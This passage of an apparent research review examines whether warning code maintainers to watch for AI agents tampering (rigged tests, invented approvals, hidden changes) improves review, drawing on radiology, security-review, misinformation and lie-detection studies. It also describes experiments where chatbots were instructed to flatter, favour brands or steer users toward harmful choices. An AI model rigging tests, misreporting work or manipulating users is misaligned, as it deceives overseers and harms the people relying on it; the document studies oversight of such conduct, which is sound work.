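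Stopping early probably doesn't fully explain the misses. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews an early test in which radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, although the second abnormality still made them miss more. Another possibility is that finding one item changes what people look for, so they keep looking for more of the same. In simulated luggage searches, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical, but they still missed some.

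The first target found may also keep taking up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues reduced the misses by ending the search at the first find, then showing the same display a little later without the found target. According to Adamo and colleagues, people then found the remaining target as often as if it had been alone from the start.

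A maintainer who finds a rigged test could miss an ordinary bug in the same way. The maintainer would still be right to reject the change, but the agent would get an incomplete list of problems. If it repairs only the test, the next version will still have the bug. Reviewing the change afresh after someone has repaired the test might help, much as showing the display again without the first target did.

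Reviewers can think they have found tampering in a clean change. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that satisfaction of search is especially dangerous in radiology when the first abnormality turns out to be harmless and the one the radiologist missed is cancer. Similarly, a maintainer who has been warned about tampering might spend ten minutes on a strange but innocent permission change and never check the date calculation. If the warning produces more false alarms, this could happen more often.

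Radiologists also miss things they were never looking for. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes satisfaction of search, in which people miss something they want to find, from missed "incidental findings", as in "look for pneumonia, miss the cancer". The wording of a watch instruction may affect which of these errors it encourages. "Review this as usual, and also look for tampering" keeps ordinary bugs among the things to find, whereas "Focus on tampering" could turn them into incidental findings.

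### Asking reviewers to focus on security

Many people who review code seem to find security problems incidentally. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, most of them software developers. When asked what kinds of issue they focused on in reviews, only 9 mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

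They also describe an experiment that Braz and others published in 2021. Developers reviewed a change containing a common vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), and many missed it although it was easy to detect. When the researchers then told them that the change contained a vulnerability, a considerable number of those who had missed it found it. This suggests that reviewers can find flaws that they miss when they aren't looking for them. But everyone who got the hint also looked at the code a second time, and no comparison group looked twice without a hint.

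In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) removed that problem by randomly assigning participants to different instructions. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering website users. Nearly two-thirds were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. All were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests.

The researchers planted two vulnerabilities. One wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a certain database error occurred. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can break quickly.

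One group reviewed the code without further instructions. A second group first read a definition of a vulnerability and a statement that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups received the same definition and statement, plus a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to the change, as they would be in practice. The shorter one had seven, all relevant. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

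| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to focus on security made a large difference, and neither checklist reliably added to it. The request still had a clear effect when Braz and colleagues repeated their analysis as if everyone who had found one vulnerability had found both, so the result did not come from people in the first group stopping after they found one.

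The paper describes people who received the request as "eight times" more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Each person had two vulnerabilities to find. The 33 people in the first group found 8 of 66 and missed 58, so their odds were 8 to 58, or 0.14. The other 117 people found 127 of 234 and missed 107, so their odds were 1.19. Dividing 1.19 by 0.14 gives a ratio of between eight and nine. The share of vulnerabilities found was only about four and a half times as high, at 54% compared with 12%. The two ratios differ because a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of shares only when both shares are small.

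The reviewers' own explanations fit the idea that the request changed what they were looking for. Those in the first group who missed the password in the log most often said they had focused on something other than security. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead". The only person in that group who found the password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake.

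Being told what to look for did not help people who lacked the knowledge to recognise it. In the three groups that received the request, people who missed the weak scrambling mostly said they didn't know enough to spot it. One of them had considered MD5 and decided it was a good choice. This may be why the checklists added so little, although 32 of the 76 people who had one thought it was helpful. An instruction to watch for tampering would have the same limitation for a maintainer who has never seen how an agent can rig a test.

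The experiment does not show whether asking reviewers to focus on security made them miss more ordinary bugs. Braz and colleagues removed other design and implementation problems from the code so that nothing would obscure the effect on the two vulnerabilities. This was sensible for their purpose, but it left no ordinary bugs for reviewers to miss. Had such bugs been left in, the first group might have found twice as many as the others, or the same number.

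There was also no version of the code without vulnerabilities, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate. Some of the improvement may have come from reviewers mentioning things they would otherwise have noticed but not reported. Three people in the first group said finding the weak scrambling wasn't their responsibility, and one would have assumed there would be a separate security assessment. The request could have changed such a person's idea of what belongs in a review without making them better at spotting flaws.

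The request differs from a watch instruction in two further ways. It told people what the review was for, while a watch instruction adds a second job to the first. The planted vulnerabilities also looked like honest mistakes that a reader could recognise from a few lines, whereas somebody who hides something on purpose can spread it over several files. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, with 374 that had missed one. Reviewers missed flaws more often when recognising them required running the code or understanding a larger part of it than when a few lines of context were enough. Asking people to focus on tampering may therefore improve detection by less than the figures for the two planted vulnerabilities suggest.

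### What happens to the other faults

A few experiments counted faults that reviewers had no special reason to look for. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an earlier reviewer's comment influences the next reviewer. They had 85 developers review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment. When the comment pointed out a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, developers were more likely to find another bug of that type, and their chances of finding other types did not change.

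This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to ask reviewers to watch for tampering, since reviewers found more of one kind of fault without finding fewer of another. But the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a loss. If half of the 85 developers saw the comment, and those who didn't see it found a certain bug 50% of the time, a drop to 40% among those who did could easily be mistaken for chance. A comment on a real bug is also more specific than a general warning because it gives the reviewer an example, much like the apples and bananas that helped Scullin and colleagues' students catch fruit words.

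The order in which reviewers read code can lead them to overlook problems that a count of bugs would not include. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied reviewers who read the changed tests before the production code, which is the code that users run. In an experiment with 93 developers and more than 150 reviews, reviewers who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the production code. However, they reported fewer maintainability issues in the production code, which are problems that make the code harder to understand or change later. In slides from a later talk, Bacchelli (2022), one of the researchers, described reviewers who saw the tests first as "250% more likely" to find the bug in the tests. If that figure is another odds ratio, the share of reviewers who found the bug rose by less than 250%.

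A maintainer who has heard that agents sometimes rig tests has good reason to read the tests first, so this experiment is quite close to one form of instruction to watch for tampering. It suggests that the maintainer would find about as many bugs in the fix but might overlook confusing or clumsy code. Clumsy code can be a reason not to merge a change, so this matters unless the main question is only whether the fix works. Some of the effect may also come from where a file appears in the review, whatever the reviewer is looking for.

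Comments from an AI system can narrow the search further. In the experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers started with an automatically generated review and others without one. Those with the automated review tended to concentrate on the places it mentioned. They found more minor issues than the others but not a greater number of serious ones, and they were neither quicker nor more confident. A tool that highlights suspicious lines could similarly draw a maintainer's attention away from ordinary bugs, which are likely to be in lines it didn't highlight.

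Reviewers may also pay less attention to whatever they think a tool has already checked. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun et al., 2026) examines how reviewers discuss test code on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. After projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically on every change, reviewers had fewer discussions about finding defects and improving tests. The researchers did not choose which projects adopted the service, so something else that changed over the same period could be responsible. But if the automatic checks did cause the decline, the maintainers of a project that installs a scanner for tampering might stop looking for tricks that the scanner can't detect.

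## When suspicion makes reviewers reject sound work

Braz and colleagues' experiment could not show how often a request to focus on security makes people reject sound code. Research on misinformation provides some indirect evidence. Psychologists have tested many ways of making people warier of false news, and often asked the same people to judge true news too. Someone who calls a true headline false makes the same kind of error as a maintainer who rejects a sound change.

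The comparison is loose for two reasons. People in these experiments usually have one job, deciding whether a claim is true or reliable, and the warning is about that job, whereas asking reviewers to watch for tampering gives them a second one. Participants also judge headlines mostly by what they already know, while a maintainer can run the code.

### Doubting true and false claims alike

In this research, a warning alone is the closest thing to an instruction to watch for tampering. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes an experiment in which Clayton and colleagues gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media. Belief in both false and true headlines fell. Clayton and colleagues concluded that such warnings could "increase distrust in legitimate information".

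Larger experiments with fuller messages have found something similar. *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford's newsletter article on the dispute over these methods, cites Hoes and colleagues (2024) as independent evidence that the methods make people more sceptical in general. Hoes and colleagues recruited 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each type of message had two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

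In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. These effects had disappeared a week later. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in the true statements, but only the two kinds of fact check reliably lowered belief in the false ones. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant.

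The version most like a watch instruction gave people tips on spotting misinformation, and it did less harm than the overall results suggest. It lowered belief in the false statements by 0.14 points in the United States and did not reliably lower belief in the true ones there or in Poland. People rated only three true statements, so the experiment could have missed a small drop. Still, it gives stronger evidence that talking about misinformation can make people doubt true statements than that tips on spotting it necessarily do.

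Other researchers have tried training people to resist misinformation. In *Bad News*, an online game that takes about 15 minutes, players pose as fake news producers and gain followers using six tricks, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three tricks used to mislead people about COVID-19. Both games are based on *inoculation theory*, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist the full-strength version later. Earlier experiments had found that people who played the games trusted false news less.

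Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five papers on these games. They measured sensitivity by the area under the curve, and people's leaning with a score that runs from −1, for those who call everything true, to 1, for those who call everything false. Three of the experiments had a comparison group that makes the pattern easy to see:

| Group | People | Area before | Area after | Leaning before | Leaning after |
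|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played *Bad News* (2020) | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Comparison group | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Played *Bad News* (2021) | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Comparison group | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Played *Go Viral!* (2021) | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Comparison group | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

After playing, people leaned further towards "false" but were hardly any better at telling true from false. The *Go Viral!* players did improve by a statistically significant amount, but so did their comparison group, so much of the gain may have come from taking the test a second time. The *Go Viral!* researchers asked people how manipulative each item was, not how reliable, so their test is closer to checking for tampering than to judging the task itself.

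Four teams of students at the University of Victoria then collected new data, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023). They had 353 undergraduates rate 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, and rate the same tweets again. Among those who played *Bad News*, ratings fell by 0.58 standard deviations for the false tweets and 0.51 for the true ones. The area under the curve did not reliably change, and the data were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones as if it had one. In one team's data, belief in the false tweets fell somewhat more than belief in the true ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

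People's leaning may change because they raise their threshold, demanding more evidence before they believe something, or because every item starts to look a little less true to them. Both produce the same scores, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn against assuming that the threshold is always what moved. A manager would have to treat the two differently. A maintainer who has started rejecting changes on weaker evidence could probably return to the old standard if asked. But if odd variable names and long commit messages have begun to look sinister, a reminder about standards might not help much.

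### The reply from inoculation researchers

Supporters of inoculation have since responded with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. If that is right, inoculation can put people on their guard without making them reject more sound material.

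Stafford found this fairly persuasive, and praised the researchers for sharing their data openly and preregistering the work (publishing their plan in advance). His one reservation was that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's test items shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically clear signs of being false, more experiments would not remove it. Stafford was wrong to count Hoes and colleagues' result as a second piece of evidence against inoculation, because they did not test inoculation and they compared average ratings rather than using signal detection theory. Their results apply to fact checks, tips and news coverage.

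By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint pooling 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reports that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but not more discerning. Prompts to think about accuracy changed neither strictness nor discernment. Financial incentives improved discernment without changing strictness.

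The preprint is weaker evidence on inoculation than its sample size suggests. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the preliminary analysis had received inoculation alone, compared with 5,015 who had received media-literacy training. The researchers also treated ratings in the middle of a scale as missing and left out participants with missing values. A warning may well move people from "probably true" to "not sure", and the analysis would miss that shift because it excludes "not sure" answers.

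The result on incentives may be more useful to people who manage reviewers. An organisation could plant both sound and faulty changes among the real work and reward correct verdicts on either kind. Rewarding reviewers only for catching faults would encourage them to reject everything.

*Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a set of slides dated 27 June 2025, is the researchers' latest account of an analysis that might settle the matter. By then, Pfänder and Altay had processed 13 experiments on fact-check labels, media-literacy training and other methods, calculating the change in d′ and in c for each. They concluded at that stage that it was "not (yet) clear" whether such methods help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical.

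### Why the analyses disagree

The two sides' results on sensitivity differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's summary, the area under the curve rose in seven of the eight groups that played a game and stayed the same in the other, for a simple average gain of 0.02. In the five comparison groups, it rose twice, fell twice and stayed the same once, for an average change of almost zero. Four of the seven rises could each be due to chance, but a model that pools dozens of experiments can detect a small, recurring gain.

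The statistical model also matters when each person rates only a few items. In the largest of the reanalysed experiments, 13,564 people each rated two true items and three false ones. That makes six possible pairs of a true item with a false one, so a single person's area can take only a few values, and one odd rating changes it a lot. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates people and experiments together and so relies less on any one person's answers.

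None of this explains the disagreement about leaning. The leaning score rose in every group that played. By the same simple averages, it rose by 0.15 in those groups and by 0.04 in the comparison groups. Simchon and colleagues found no such shift. Their experiments included videos as well as games, and one guess is that videos are less likely to make people doubt everything.

The choice of test items can make reviewers seem better at telling faulty work from sound work when they have only become stricter. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of faulty changes, 99% of obviously sound changes and 70% of sound changes that look a little odd. Suppose a warning then makes them stricter without changing their sensitivity. Approvals would fall much more for faulty changes than for obviously sound ones, so a test that left out the odd-looking sound changes could mistake the added strictness for better judgment.

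| Kind of change | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40% | 25% |
| Sound, obviously so | 99% | 97% |
| Sound, but odd-looking | 70% | 54% |

The warning shifts each figure by the same 0.42 standard deviations on the scale of impressions. An experimenter who tested only the obvious cases would report that the warning made reviewers reject 15 more of every hundred faulty changes and only two more of every hundred sound ones. When the sound changes look odd, reviewers reject 16 more of every hundred. Signal detection measures are meant to distinguish this shift from better judgment, but they become unreliable when nearly everyone judges the true items correctly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham limit their conclusion to tests with comparable true and false items.

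Results can even vary between sets of items in the same experiment. In one 2020 test of *Bad News*, the players' leaning score rose from 0.21 to 0.36 with one set of news items. With another set it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, which could be due to chance. A test of an instruction to watch for tampering is likely to have the same problem if it uses only a dozen code changes.

The choice of test items can also make training look more effective than it is. *Bad News* teaches people to notice emotional language and conspiracy theories, so players will score better if only the false items use those tricks. But they may be no better at spotting a false story told in a flat tone, and they may start to doubt a true story told with feeling. Similarly, warning maintainers about altered tests would help them in an experiment where every faulty change had an altered test. In a real project, developers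 often alter tests for good reasons, so the same warning could make maintainers doubt sound changes.

The share of false items may also matter. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, three-quarters of the tweets (24 of 32) were false. Students leaned towards "false" before they had played anything, and even the *Tetris* group became slightly stricter the second time. Both groups saw the same mixture, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. But someone who has just learned about fake news and then sees mostly false tweets has more reason to think the lesson applies than a maintainer who gets the same lesson and then reads fifty honest changes.

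The difference between training and a warning probably matters most for an organisation deciding what to tell its reviewers. The favourable results come from games and videos that show people particular tricks and explain how they work. Clayton and colleagues' warning gave people a reason to doubt but no better way of deciding what to doubt, and people in that situation can easily change only how much they believe. Telling reviewers to "watch out for manipulation" is the same kind of warning. A half-hour session with examples of rigged tests and invented approvals would be more like the games and would have a better chance of improving sensitivity.

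### Suspicion and lie detection

Deception researchers have studied suspicion for longer, and in settings where someone really is trying to mislead. Their participants typically watch or listen to people who are either lying or telling the truth, then say which. Levine and colleagues describe a *truth bias*, which is people's tendency to believe what they hear whether or not it is true.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of many of these experiments. People correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which makes 54% overall if half the statements are lies. Counting "lie" as the "yes" answer gives a hit rate of 47%, a false alarm rate of 39% and a d′ of about 0.2, so people can barely tell lies from truths.

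With sensitivity that low, suspicion can change many verdicts without changing overall accuracy. If a warning turned the truth bias into an equally strong bias towards disbelief, people would catch 61% of lies and believe 47% of truths, and would still be right 54% of the time. An experimenter who reported only the 54% would conclude that suspicion does nothing. *The Effect of Suspicion on Deception Detection Accuracy* (Kim and Levine, 2011) discusses this possibility as "opposing effects", in which suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, so average accuracy may not show either effect.

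Professional experience does not seem to protect people from this. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Meissner and Kassin used signal detection theory to compare police investigators and people trained in lie detection with people who had neither the experience nor the training. The investigators and trained participants were no better at telling lies from truths, but they were more inclined to call a statement a lie and more confident in their judgments. Reviewers who spend years looking for fraud may develop the same bias, especially if they hear about the frauds they missed but seldom about the honest people they accused.

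A maintainer who suspects a rigged test can write another test, whereas a viewer who suspects that a person on video is lying can only watch more closely, and liars give few reliable signs. Suspicion that leads to such a check could raise sensitivity as well as move the threshold, so the results on lie detection are probably too pessimistic a guide to code review. They may be a fair guide to the parts of a review that nobody can check quickly, such as whether an agent's account of its own reasoning is honest.

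Whether extra suspicion does harm also depends on how suspicious people already are. They start out too trusting when detecting lies, but too skeptical when judging news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as far more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. A warning that makes such people stricter pushes them further toward doubting true news.

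Expert code reviewers may be in a similar position, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches their projects had already merged. If reviewers are already strict and most changes are sound, a stricter threshold lowers accuracy, as in the invented example, where it fell from 79% to 71%. But a push towards rejection might help reviewers who approve nearly everything an AI agent submits, even if their sensitivity stayed the same, provided that enough of the agent's work is faulty.

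A warning may not move the threshold equally for all work. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people fall for misinformation. It separates sensitivity and the overall threshold from a third factor, the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views. A maintainer who already dislikes AI-written code might respond to a warning by rejecting more of the agent's changes but no more of anyone else's. The average increase in rejections across all changes would then understate the effect on the agent's work.

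### A warning on AI answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning on people who were judging an AI system's output. In the experiment, 419 people in the United States rated answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had given to general-knowledge questions. The researchers took the questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built to test whether AI models repeat common falsehoods, and left out divisive topics such as politics and religion.

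They had the model write three answers to each question: a true one, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For one question, the true answer gave a colour as white, the answer with a minor error gave it as "pale violet", and the answer with a major error gave it as neon green and claimed that the world's space agencies were keeping a secret. Each participant rated 18 answers to different questions, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For 212 participants, every answer carried the notice "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The other 207 saw no notice.

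| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor errors | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major errors | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor errors rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people more doubtful of the wrong answers but not of the true ones. The true answers had plenty of room to fall, since their average was a full point below the top of the scale. The experiment was also large enough to make this result fairly convincing. The plausible range for the change in the true answers, calculated from the test that Nahar and colleagues report, runs from a fall of about 0.08 points to a rise of about 0.12. Even a fall of 0.08 would be only half the drop for minor errors.

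This looks like an improvement in sensitivity, though average ratings cannot establish that, for the reasons Higham and colleagues gave. The effect was also small, with the warning explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings of minor errors and 2% for major ones. People who had seen the warning still marked only a third of the minor errors as inaccurate, fewer than the 40% expected from choosing at random among the five ratings. The warning made people more likely to press "dislike" on wrong answers but no less likely to press "like" or "share".

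Several things may explain why this warning did better than Clayton and colleagues'. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were mostly educated and comfortable with technology, may have known enough for extra care to improve their answers. Few people have strong feelings about the questions they were asked. The warning appeared beside every answer, so participants didn't have to remember it. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so anyone who took the warning seriously soon found that it was justified.

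The experiment used a model from January 2024 that is now several generations old, and the researchers had asked it to make the errors. Nahar and colleagues thought newer models were unlikely to write much more believable falsehoods, but they based this partly on comparisons between different sizes of GPT-2, an even older model. A reviewer today is more likely to face a long, competent piece of work with one mistake in it than a short answer, and the size of the effect may not carry over. It could be smaller, because subtler errors are hard for even a careful reader to notice, or larger, because readers miss more of them without extra care.

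The notice's wording also limits the comparison. People had to judge accuracy, so telling them that answers might be inaccurate amounted to a reminder to do the main task carefully. The notice did not suggest that anyone was trying to fool them. A maintainer who hears that an agent makes mistakes can check the date calculation, find it correct and stop worrying about it. But if the maintainer hears that the agent may be hiding something, they have a reason to keep doubting the calculation even after it passes a test, because the test might be part of the trick.

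## Why spotting manipulation need not improve the verdict

An agent can attach an invented approval to a correct fix, so a maintainer who judges the fix by the deception may reject good work. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook makes a similar point about news in a podcast interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*. Emotional language grabs people's attention, but it doesn't make a claim false, and legitimate news often uses it too.

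How far a sign of manipulation should change the verdict depends on how much more often it appears in faulty work than in sound work. The rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds of a fault, given the sign = odds before × (share of faulty work with the sign ÷ share of sound work with the sign)

Suppose one change in five is faulty, which makes the odds 1 to 4, or 0.25. With invented figures for three signs, the rule gives these results:

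| Sign | Faulty changes with it | Sound changes with it | Ratio | Chance of a fault once seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test rewritten so that it always passes | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| A description that flatters the maintainer | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A description that presses for a quick merge | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |

Learning to spot flattery perfectly would hardly improve a maintainer's judgment of the code, but learning to spot rigged tests would improve it a good deal. A maintainer who treated all three signs as equally damning would reject a lot of sound work.

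### When better recognition leaves judgement unchanged

Most tests of training against manipulation have asked people to identify the technique used, often in made-up posts that contain no true or false claim. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, asked whether the training also helps people tell truth from falsehood. In five online experiments with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real examples of true and false news. They varied whether the headlines contained emotional manipulation, so a true headline could be manipulative and a false one plainly worded.

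An inoculation video about emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it but had no effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. A reviewer who responded the same way would get better at spotting tampering but no better at judging the task itself.

The experiments' design explains part of this. If manipulation is as common in true headlines as in false ones, the ratio in the formula is 1, and noticing the manipulation can't help anyone who draws the right conclusion from it. Outside the laboratory, false news may well be more emotional than true news, in which case spotting the emotion would help a little. The experiments are evidence against the idea that learning to spot manipulation makes people more careful readers in general, because more careful readers would have done better even when emotional language didn't indicate whether a headline was true.

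Pennycook and colleagues also combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws people's attention to whether things are true. The combination made people better at telling true headlines from false ones, although neither part did so alone. They improved because they became more willing to believe the true headlines.

One explanation is that learning to distrust emotional language gives people a new reason to doubt true headlines that use it. A reminder to judge whether a headline is true could stop them from judging it by its tone. This fits Pfänder and Altay's finding that people are worse at recognising true news than false news, which leaves more room for improvement on true news. But this can't be the full explanation, because undoing any harm from the video would only have returned people to where they started, and they did better than that. In *Does misinformation inoculation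 really work?*, a summary for health communicators, Khimani reports the researchers' own theory that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media. Perhaps the video teaches people to set aside emotional language, and the prompt gives them a reason to check whether the headline's claim is true.

A comparison of six inoculation messages about climate change also favours mentioning accuracy. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, only the message that asked people to reflect on the accuracy of climate information made them better at sorting true statements from false ones. The other five covered subjects such as scientific consensus and trust, and any effects they had were smaller than the cutoff the researchers had set. The accuracy message worked on its own here, but it was itself an inoculation, not a reminder added to one.

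Training can help people spot manipulation without making everything look suspicious. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, people rated how manipulative headlines seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Trained participants gave climate "doom" headlines an average of 5.34, compared with 4.40 among untrained participants. The two groups rated standard climate headlines almost identically, at 3.33 and 3.31. The gap between the two kinds of headline was 0.68 standard deviations wider among trained participants, a fairly large effect.

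The same ratings show how easily people confuse the two judgements. Without any training, right-leaning participants rated the standard headlines 4.00 for manipulation, while left-leaning participants rated them 2.71. That difference is larger than the effect of the training on the doom headlines. Some participants probably called a headline manipulative because they disagreed with it. A maintainer who thinks a fix is badly designed could similarly see tampering in it, so a report of tampering may partly reflect the maintainer's verdict on the main task.

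People may also fail to use what they have learned unless someone asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) told participants to browse a simulated feed as they usually would. They interrupted the browsing with a video of about a minute and a half, which covered emotional manipulation for some participants and an unrelated subject, such as curling, for others. They recorded which posts people liked and shared.

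Across four experiments with 3,832 people, Wang and colleagues found that the training video slightly reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts, by 0.16 standard deviations. This effect disappeared when the feed also included posts with other kinds of manipulation, such as personal attacks and scapegoating. With real tweets, the video made almost no difference to anything they measured, though emotional language in a real tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, so participants may have been sensible to ignore it.

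Maintainers who are told to watch for tampering are in a better position than these participants, because they have been prompted to look for it. But if a project trains its maintainers to recognise rigged tests and then doesn't mention tampering when they review, they could easily fail to use that training.

### Noticing a trick and following it anyway

People can recognise manipulation and still do what the manipulator wants. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Werner and colleagues in which participants who realised an AI assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. They also note that people may resist a trick without consciously recognising it. Their own experiment measured recognition and resistance separately.

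In the study, 150 people in the United States planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation with the help of a chatbot. In 10 of its 28 messages, the researchers had the chatbot use a *dark pattern*, a trick that steers people in ways that may conflict with their interests. It flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic nobody had raised or encouraged something harmful. For example, it praised one hotel warmly but gave a cheaper, better-rated one nearby a single flat sentence. Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. After each message that did contain one, they chose whether to go along with the chatbot.

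One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five tricks beforehand, and one of these also drafted an example. The other two groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked when a separate AI model detected a trick. The alert named the suspected trick and prompted people to reconsider the message. One of these two groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

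| Group (30 people each) | Steered messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus drafting an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four out of five participants flagged none of the steered messages, and the differences in flagging between groups could be due to chance. Only the dismissible alerts reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot. The briefing, the closest of these to an instruction to watch for tampering, did not reliably reduce it. But both briefed groups followed about 12 percentage points fewer suggestions than the group with no help, and an experiment with 30 people per group could easily fail to confirm a real effect of that size.

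The alerts may have helped people resist tricks they hadn't recognised. The flags are weak evidence for this, because someone who has just seen an alert about a message has little reason to flag it too. The ratings people gave at the end are better evidence. When asked how present dark patterns had been, from 1 to 7, people with dismissible alerts gave an average of 3.1, and people with no help gave 3.5. The alerts changed what people did without making them report more manipulation afterwards.

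The evidence that people recognised tricks and still gave in is less convincing. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories more often than any other trick, in 14% of cases, and followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. They didn't follow the other 27%, so every flag could have come from someone who resisted.

Following a suggestion was often not a mistake. A chatbot that falsely claims to remember the smell of the bread may still be recommending a good bakery. The share of suggestions followed therefore measures how far people went along with the chatbot, not how well they judged its advice. The choice of hotel comes closer to a main task with a right answer, because participants could look up the prices and ratings. Half of the people with no help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. In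 a group of 30, that is 15 people compared with 4. Some of the people with alerts may have compared the two hotels, while others may just have avoided whichever one triggered an alert.

Participants also made choices after ordinary messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report the results. Without those results, we can't tell whether the alerts improved people's judgement or only made them more reluctant to accept anything. The alerts did give people some reason to be more reluctant in general. In the group that could dismiss alerts, the dog barked at about 4 of the 18 ordinary messages each person saw, although human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of a sample of such messages. The paper cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which errors by a wearable fact-checker could turn people away from accurate content.

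### Judging advice after learning the adviser's motive

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave people much more detail about the manipulation while it was happening. Their 488 participants asked an AI agent for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions if they asked about managing money.

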